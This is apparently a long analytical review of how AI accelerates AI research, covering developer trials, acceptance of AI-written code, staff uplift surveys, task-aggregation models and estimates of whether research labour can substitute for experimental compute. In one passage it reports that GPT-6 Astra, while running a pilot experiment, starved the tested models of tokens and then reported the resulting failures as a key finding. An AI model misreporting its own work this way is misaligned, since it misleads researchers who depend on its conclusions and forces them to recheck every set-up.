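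The trial can understate the speed-up from AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI, and submits 70 hours' worth, on which AI saves 18 percent of the time. On the 30 hours' worth held back, AI is ten times as fast. The trial would record a speed-up of 1.22, while the true figure would be 100 / (57.4 + 3), or 1.66. These shares are invented, and no data exist on the tasks that developers held back. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found that AI sped up the submitted tasks by 6 percent overall, but by 12 percent where developers had predicted a large saving. This suggests that developers could tell to some extent where AI would help, and that the tasks they held back were probably among the best for it.

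Timing had become unreliable too. Developers often started an unrelated task while an agent worked, which made it unclear how much time to count toward each task. METR concluded that it had to change the design, but each alternative has a drawback. Short, intense experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but are expensive. Having each developer use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but keen AI users would be even less willing to join. A fixed task, as in METR's later pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, also prevents this, but a single task may not represent a whole job.

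### Usable work

The slowdown in early 2025 surprised experts partly because leading models could already resolve 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Some of that code was probably not good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes from five models. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change.

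Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent acceptance scored 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. Acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below test scores on average.

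Reviewers rejected some of the changes only for poor style, and others because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the review and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

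Acceptance also rose more slowly than scores, by a difference of 9.6 points a year across all five models. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore only weak evidence that scores overstate the rate of improvement, though it is good evidence that they overstate the level of usefulness.

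Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI points out that programmers write these tests to check one particular change, so they can be too strict about how a model solves the problem. This error seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of them.

Much of a researcher's work has no automatic test, so Epoch AI has people grade models on tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, which included designing research, drafting short reports and building data tools. Each model had about as much context as a new employee and one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of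 the criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all the criteria, because otherwise a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

Some of those mistakes are hard to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and benchmark scores don't measure the time it takes to check the set-up.

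*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. A model can therefore lead a general index without doing work that an employer would accept.

A strict pass mark can hide progress until a model reaches it. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a benchmark of real freelance projects. The best agent at the benchmark's launch matched a paid professional on 2.5 percent of projects, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent. The share of acceptable work is low but rising quickly. The projects include architecture and animation,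 so these results are weak evidence about AI research in particular.

### Estimates of uplift

As a possible alternative to trials, Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper bound on productivity gains. Transcripts can overstate gains because they cover only work that people chose to give to an agent, including work that nobody would have done by hand. If an agent helps someone build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20, the estimated saving is 19 hours, even if the dashboard was worth only two hours of work.

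METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire. The median answers implied that AI multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. On one of these questions, respondents also estimated that the multiplier had been 1.3 a year before the survey and expected it to be 2.5 a year after.

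METR thinks averages of this size are plausible but may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

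The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from an internal Anthropic poll of 130 people on Slack, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's previous surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each had fewer than 20 people.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR considered the survey little evidence either way, because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, and its argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The Mythos poll had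 a larger sample, but Anthropic published almost nothing about what it had asked.

### What "four times" can mean

The wording of the question matters because one person can truthfully give several answers. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 30 of them on meetings, reading and planning, without using AI. In the other ten hours, the researcher and an agent write code that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the researcher would have written only the most important quarter of that code. If the other three quarters are worth a third as much per hour of hand work, all the code is worth 20 hours of the researcher's ordinary work, ten for the important part and ten for the rest.

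| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the tasks given to the agent | 40 / 10 | 4 |
| Time to repeat the whole week's work without AI | (30 + 40) / 40 | 1.75 |
| Value of the week's work | (30 + 20) / 40 | 1.25 |

Even the time needed to repeat a whole week's work without AI can overstate the gain in research productivity. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Repeating that week's work without AI would take 3.9 times as long (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), but the website may add little to the academic's research.

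Ryan Greenblatt gives a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company's **serial labour acceleration** is X if AI makes it as productive as it would be without AI but with employees who did everything X times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. If X were 4, a 40-hour week with AI would be worth 160 hours without it. In the example above, it is worth about 50 hours.

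Greenblatt distinguishes this from parallel labour acceleration, which is how many times larger the company would have to be to do as well without AI. With Davidson and Houlden's discount for duplicated work, having four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, while having researchers work four times as fast would make it twice as fast.

Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic had a serial labour acceleration of 4 with Mythos Preview. With low confidence, he guesses it was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone. He believes well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

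Anthropic's own forecast gives another reason for doubt. The company wrote that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or a roughly 40-fold uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, which assumes that algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress, a serial labour acceleration of only about 5.3 would double the pace, and one of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. Redwood Research reports that the doubling takes an acceleration of about 8 in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Either Anthropic was using a very different forecasting model, or its "four times" meant something much weaker than serial labour acceleration.

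METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys compare the time their current tasks take with the time those tasks would take by hand. If so, METR's own survey gives a rough conversion. Its respondents reported a speed-up of 3 and a gain in value of 1.4 to 2, so a speed-up of 4 would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers did in the 2025 trial, the range drops to 1.2–1.8, which includes Greenblatt's guess. This calculation combines numbers from different people and older tools, so it shows only that a reported speed-up of 4 is easily compatible with a true figure of 1.5 at the same company.

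Kwa (2026) disputes the low estimate, arguing that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies an uplift above 2, although others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's 1.55 is also a guess about a single model, and by autumn Anthropic staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift with newer models.

### Correcting a score

A simple model shows why a benchmark score can't be read as a time saving. Suppose a developer first gives every task to an agent, and does it by hand if the result is unusable. Let p be the share of results that are usable, and c the time spent on instructions and checking, as a fraction of the time the task would take by hand. Then

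speed-up = 1 / (c + 1 − p)

AI saves time only if p is greater than c. The table sets c to 0.2 and compares a naive reading of the score with METR's finding that about half of passing changes are usable.

| Test score | Speed-up if all passing work is usable | Speed-up if half of it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.25 |

With the correction, a rise in the score from 60 to 80 percent makes the developer about 13 percent faster, rather than 50 percent faster as on the naive reading. If instructions and checking took 40 percent of the time instead of 20, the developer with the 60 percent model would be slower than without AI, as the developers were in 2025. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a sensible developer would not give the agent difficult tasks and would ask it to repair rejected work.

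Some corrections apply to the score itself, and others to estimates of uplift from trials and surveys:

| What needs correcting | Direction | Evidence on the size |
|---|---|---|
| Score: passing work may be unusable | down | about half of passing changes, for models from 2025 |
| Score: tests may reject good work | up | 1 of 27 issues in METR's sample |
| Score: the agent gets no feedback from people | up | not measured |
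| Score: benchmarks omit open-ended work | down | no recent model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
| Trial: people withhold the tasks where AI helps most | up | not measured, and likely to grow |
| Survey: people overestimate their own speed | down | a factor of about 1.5 in early 2025 |
| Survey: people report speed instead of value | down | medians of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value |

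When benchmark scores are used to estimate productivity, the corrections that lower the estimate look larger than those that raise it, at least for the models METR and Epoch AI tested. The downward corrections apply more clearly to the level of productivity than to its trend. Higher scores probably do go with more productive technical workers, since between early 2025 and early 2026 scores rose, the original developers went from being slower with AI to being faster, and survey respondents reported larger gains in value. Trials are more likely to underestimate the uplift, and staff surveys are more likely to overestimate it. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a labour uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 fits this evidence better than 4, but nobody has measured it with a method that avoids both errors.

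## How task speed-ups add up to a research speed-up

Trials and surveys estimate labour uplift across a person's whole job. Another way to estimate it is to combine three quantities: how much AI speeds up each research task, how much time each task takes, and how far extra output from one task makes up for slow work on another. Benchmarks give evidence only about the speed-ups, and only for the tasks they contain.

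### One example under three rules

Suppose some tasks fill 80 percent of researchers' time and AI makes all of them ten times faster. The other 20 percent, such as choosing what to study, takes as long as before. A tenfold speed-up is high but not absurd. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven staff members saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on work they did with Claude Code.

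If research needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions, a project that took 100 hours now takes 20 hours of slow work and 8 hours of fast work:

uplift = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the fast tasks took no time, the 20 slow hours would remain, so uplift cannot exceed 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

A Cobb-Douglas rule assumes that the output of one task can partly replace the output of another. For example, a researcher who can run ten times as many analyses may not need to choose them so carefully. Under this rule, a tenfold speed-up on tasks with a combined weight of 0.8 gives an uplift of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and uplift keeps growing without limit as those tasks get faster.

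CES functions cover the cases in between. In this section σ describes how easily one research task replaces another, which is a different quantity from the σ between labour and experimental compute. If s is the share of time that the accelerated tasks took before AI, and g is their speed-up, then

uplift = [s · g^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, the example gives an uplift of about 4.9 and a ceiling of 25. The table adds two possible improvements: AI that is another ten times faster and AI that can help with another tenth of the work.

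| Accelerated tasks | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | CES (σ = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of time, 10 times faster | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 80% of time, 100 times faster | 4.8 | 12.8 | 39.8 |
| 90% of time, 10 times faster | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

With fixed proportions, a company gains more from extending AI to another tenth of the work than from making AI ten times faster at the work it already does. Under the other two rules, the company gains more from the extra speed.

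All these figures are labour uplifts. With a labour exponent of 0.5 and a λ of 0.75, as in the worked example at the start, the top row gives research speed-ups of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. The choice of rule makes little difference in that row, but in the second row the research speed-up ranges from 1.8 to 4.0.

### Moving hours to the slow tasks

The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in the best possible way after AI arrives. If they keep spending 80 percent of their hours on the accelerated tasks, the results can be much worse:

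| Rule | Uplift if hours stay the same | Uplift if hours move | Share of hours on accelerated tasks after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 3.6 | 29% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 6.3 | 6.3 | 80% |

With fixed proportions and unchanged hours, the company produces ten times as much code and analysis but has no additional ideas to apply them to, so it gains nothing. Under Cobb-Douglas, the best division of time never changes. Real companies probably fall between the two uplift columns, because an engineer who no longer needs to write code may not be good at choosing research directions.

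Moving staff hours from one task to another also creates new slow tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that staff will shift from writing code to reviewing it, and warns that review will slow AI development if people cannot keep up with the code Claude produces.

### Benchmark tasks as a sample of research

The example treats 80 percent of the work as equally easy to speed up. Benchmarks encourage this mistake because most of their tasks have a clear goal and an automatic score, and AI does best on such tasks.

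Anthropic's results show very rapid progress on a well-specified task, but the company still reports large gaps in performance when Claude has to choose the goal. The company tests each new model by having it speed up the training code for a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These factors describe how much faster the code runs, so they are not estimates of g.

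In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic chose moments when the human had chosen badly and used a Claude model as the judge, the result is evidence that the models have improved, but not that they match people.

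Even a small correction for this bias lowers the estimated uplift a lot. If only half of the accelerated work resembles benchmark tasks and becomes ten times faster, while the other half becomes twice as fast, uplift falls from 3.6 to 2.3 with fixed proportions and from 6.3 to 3.3 under Cobb-Douglas.

Averaging benchmark results adds a further bias. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that a percentage of correct answers is an arithmetic mean, in which success on some tasks fully makes up for failure on others. That suits an exam, but in much research one failed step can ruin the whole project. If 80% of tasks run 10 times as fast and the other 20% run at their original speed, the arithmetic mean of the speeds is 8.2, while the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the slow tasks, is 3.6.

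Jones suggests building benchmarks that could supply the missing numbers. PaperBench already divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 parts that can be graded separately. Researchers could count the parts that AI does reliably and more cheaply than people, then vary the effort spent on different parts to estimate σ, although the results would describe only replication.

### Kwa's inference from merged code

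Another approach starts from what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. In July, Kwa (2026) argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that this figure implies a labour uplift above 2, even if AI helped only with coding.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

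To allow for other values of σ, he uses the CES formula above and an identity. If M is the increase in code output, then

M = g × (coding hours now / coding hours before)

Staff who divide their time sensibly will spend fewer hours on coding if code is a poor substitute for other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding far more than eight times faster. Combining the two equations gives M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), where U is the uplift. Kwa sets M to 8 and solves for the rest:

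| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because M happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which equals zero at that value. The table also gives some evidence about σ. Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers now spend 3.5 percent of their time coding, so he concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. With fixed proportions, code output could never have more than doubled.

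The share of time spent coding, which Kwa says he is very unsure of, affects the uplift much more than σ does. The Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of 2 if coding had taken a third of researchers' time and 4.3 if it had taken 70 percent.

Lines of code are also a weak measure of output, and Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa discusses several reasons:

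- **AI speeds up unimportant code more.** If code that matters a great deal gets a much smaller speed-up, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- **AI writes longer code.** In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code and, with the previous correction, an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.
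- **People write code they barely need.** Kwa's colleagues at METR have made tools such as a visualiser for the dependencies between a project's tasks, which they would not have built by hand.
- **Coding with AI is fun.** Researchers may spend more time on it than is good for their research.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times within two quarters. His central estimate of uplift is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush gives the objections more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 under Cobb-Douglas. The two uplift estimates, 1.6 and 2.5, are close to the ends of the range that trials and surveys support.

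The count may also include code that isn't for research. In a reply to the LessWrong copy of *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, one reader argued that much of the new code probably belongs to products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research. Another reader, who builds products with agents, said that their team now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, as we would expect under fixed proportions. Anthropic could settle part of this by counting research code separately and measuring how much of it is redundant.

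### Tasks that resist automation

Economists studied this problem in whole economies before applying it to AI research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draw on an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Productivity in farming and manufacturing rose quickly, but their share of the economy often fell, while services, whose productivity grew more slowly, took up more of it. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The same shift occurs in the fixed-proportions example, where the accelerated tasks fall from 80 to 29 percent of researchers' time and the slow tasks take up most of it.

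Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks "weak links". He notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up economic growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

Benjamin Jones calculates how much weak links could matter in research. In his main example σ is 0.5, which is roughly what an earlier study he co-wrote found for the median scientific or technological field. That study looked at how people's contributions combine in teams, so its value may not hold for people and AI. He assumes that machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and half of research tasks, and that each laboratory divides its budget in the best way. The initial effects on the pace of progress are:

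| Change | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times as fast |
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of those tasks, and other machines stay the same | 1.44 times as fast |
| Machines take over all human tasks but get no better | 2.25 times as fast |
| Infinitely good machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times as fast |
| Infinitely good machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times as fast |

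In this example, research cannot speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of the tasks that people now do, however intelligent the AI is. Beyond that point, the required gain in machine productivity falls quickly, from about 100-fold when AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks to about tenfold when it takes over 80 percent.

These numbers are not forecasts for AI companies, where researchers work mostly on computers and computing takes up much more than a third of the budget. Benjamin Jones expects far larger gains in fields such as software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, than in drug development or particle physics. But the result shows that a very high score on a narrow set of tasks is weak evidence of how fast a whole field will advance.

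### When automation is fast enough

All these ceilings assume that the set of human tasks stays fixed. When people can spend all their time on the tasks that only they can do, the ceiling on labour uplift is

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks that AI cannot do. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 25 when h is 20 percent and 100 when h is 10 percent. Each halving of h multiplies it by four. If AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling therefore rises exponentially, even though some human tasks always remain.

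*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a network of research fields with two feedback loops. Progress in one field can help research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

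One simulation assumes that software research is fully automated and that 5 percent of research in other sectors is automated. Output then grows without limit within six years, and bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. Because the simulation starts with software research already automated, it does not predict when the six years would begin. It also describes a broader process than self-sustaining acceleration, because the growing economy pays for additional research.

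### Efficiency and capability

A rising benchmark score can mean that AI does new tasks, or that it does familiar ones better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two. In his October model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Doing the same task to a higher standard also counts as a gain in efficiency, although Eth and Davidson would call it a gain in capability.

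The Jones equation has no such distinction, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, like Chan and colleagues, doubts this.

The next table shows why progress on one side is not enough. It uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 and invented inputs. It sets the research output of the human staff alone to 1.

| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 95% of tasks |
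|---|---|---|
| 4 times the human workforce | 3.2 | 5 |
| 400 times the human workforce | 4.0 | 210 |

A hundredfold increase in AI labour hardly helps when half the tasks are automated, because people cannot keep up with the other half. Automating nearly everything also helps little when there are only four AI workers per human, because the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and output cannot exceed the total labour supply of 5. Making both changes raises output from 3.2 to 210.

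For acceleration to sustain itself, both quantities have to improve fast enough as AI technology, A, advances:

efficiency condition: λ · η > β

capability condition: λ · μ > (1−σ) · β

When A rises by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of human-only tasks falls by μ percent. The efficiency condition is close to the familiar requirement that r exceed 1. The capability condition gets easier to meet as σ rises, because human-only tasks then hold back the other tasks less.

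Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives a return that must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency from the falling cost of running and training models at a fixed level of performance. He estimates that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so the return is just above 1.

The return to capability is harder to estimate because there is no public list of research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each is automated, but published only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and takes the spread of task lengths from METR's test suite. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.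 He attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute.

| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

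Biased samples are a problem for the capability estimate too. METR's 96 tasks all have clear instructions and a score, and their lengths may not match those of real research. With the lowest value Tadepalli considers for the spread of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30 percent of the remaining work. The central estimate would then fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above 1. A more serious possibility is that the last tasks left to humans are difficult because nobody can specify them, whatever their length. Longer horizons on well-specified tasks would then be weak evidence of how soon AI could do the remaining ones.

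The model also represents AI with much better research judgement than any human only as an efficiency gain on one task, and it never reaches full automation. Both limitations could make it underestimate acceleration. It could also overestimate acceleration, because it includes compute only as a way to run AI workers. The two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore both hold while a shortage of compute for experiments still prevented it.

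## Can research labour substitute for experimental compute?

How much a shortage of experimental compute would slow automated research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between that compute and research labour. The few direct estimates range from about zero to 2.6. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size or need larger experiments whenever the leading models get larger.

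### What depends on σ

Whitfill and Wu work out when progress would accelerate after full automation. They assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, and that the stock of chips is fixed. In the notation of the Jones equation, with a as the labour exponent, their conditions are:

| σ | Condition for acceleration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | λ > β | returns to research, r, exceed 1 |
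| exactly 1 | a · λ > β | r exceeds 1 after a discount for scarce compute |
| below 1 | β < 0 | ideas get easier to find |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

### Inferring σ from prices

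Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies buy. A company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ determines how much more. With w for a researcher's wage and p for the price of a unit of compute, the CES function gives

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them are for DeepMind. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the GPUs each company probably used.

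Research compute is the least reliably estimated variable. Whitfill and Wu take a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and apply that ratio to every company in every year.

### One assumption, two answers

The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful to researchers in every year. But if they have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, an experiment that was informative in 2015 would be far too small in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate another version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

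number of experiments = x · E/T

T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If runs a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Replacing E with this number in the CES function adds the term (1−σ) · ln T to the equation.

The table gives both sets of estimates, with standard errors in parentheses:

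| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in this model, so the estimate in the right-hand column is effectively zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the underlying data, which raises the main standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. With these larger errors, the raw-compute estimate is still clearly above 1, but the frontier estimate is compatible with values up to about 0.7, the figure for US manufacturing.

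Both versions describe the same purchases. Suppose that compute becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, that training runs grow 36-fold, and that research compute per researcher grows 36-fold too. These numbers are invented, but they come close to reproducing the two main estimates:

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls to a quarter | rises ninefold |
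| Quantity per researcher | rises 36-fold | stays the same |
| σ | ln 36 / ln 4 = 2.58 | ln 1 / ln 9 = 0 |

In both columns, spending on compute rises ninefold relative to spending on wages. If compute got cheaper over this period, this suggests that companies were using it in place of researchers. If experiments got more expensive, it suggests that companies had no substitute for them.

The two economists leaned towards the frontier version when they first presented the work. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ, but σ changed completely. They conceded that this argument was far from conclusive, because adding training compute could make the estimate worse if both versions were wrong.

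Another reason for doubt is that the data fix research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices, and errors in the training figures would tend to push σ down. Adding training compute could therefore have lowered σ sharply even if the raw-compute version were correct.

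The ratio of research to training compute is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. That would make the ratio nine, which is 27 times as high as one third. An error of this size does not matter if it is the same every year, but nobody has shown that it is.

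### Objections to the estimates

Critics of the paper questioned whether AI companies minimise costs as the method requires. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the company should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic thought it spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninefold discrepancy. The economists replied that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. Using that ratio still leaves a discrepancy of about 3.5-fold.

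They accepted the general point. A company that is growing very quickly cannot hire and train people as fast as it would like, so it has fewer staff than it would choose based on prices alone. It may also get chips through a partnership, or at a discount for buying in bulk. These distortions have probably changed over the decade, which would bias the estimate of σ. The economists suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the equation as a partial remedy.

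Another critic pointed out that the compute figures are far too low. The paper's method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at around $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The economists replied that an error by a constant factor changes only the constant in the equation, not σ, as long as the factor does not vary with relative prices. They agreed that the mismatch should make readers less certain of the results.

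A more damaging objection is that experiments of a fixed capability have become cheaper much faster than GPU rental has, because better algorithms let researchers run them on fewer chips. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted prices for this, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, their raw-compute estimate of σ fell from well above 1 to 0.89. They call the adjusted result "qualitatively similar" to the main one, even though σ is now below 1. The frontier estimate hardly changes, because better algorithms make the experiments and the training runs cheaper by the same factor.

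Even a precise estimate might not apply to automated research. The industry was tiny in 2014, and σ may have changed as it grew. Full automation would also push the ratio of labour to compute far outside the sample's range. The economists agreed, and added that if σ falls as labour becomes abundant, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out. They also agreed that their method treats all labour as identical, so it cannot show whether smarter or faster researchers would need less compute.

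### Evidence from computer vision

In an earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used differences between research papers instead of prices. They collected 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated the computation each used, its improvement over an earlier baseline model, and the strength of its research team. They measured team strength with a neural network they trained to predict a paper's citations and journal quality from its authors' track records.

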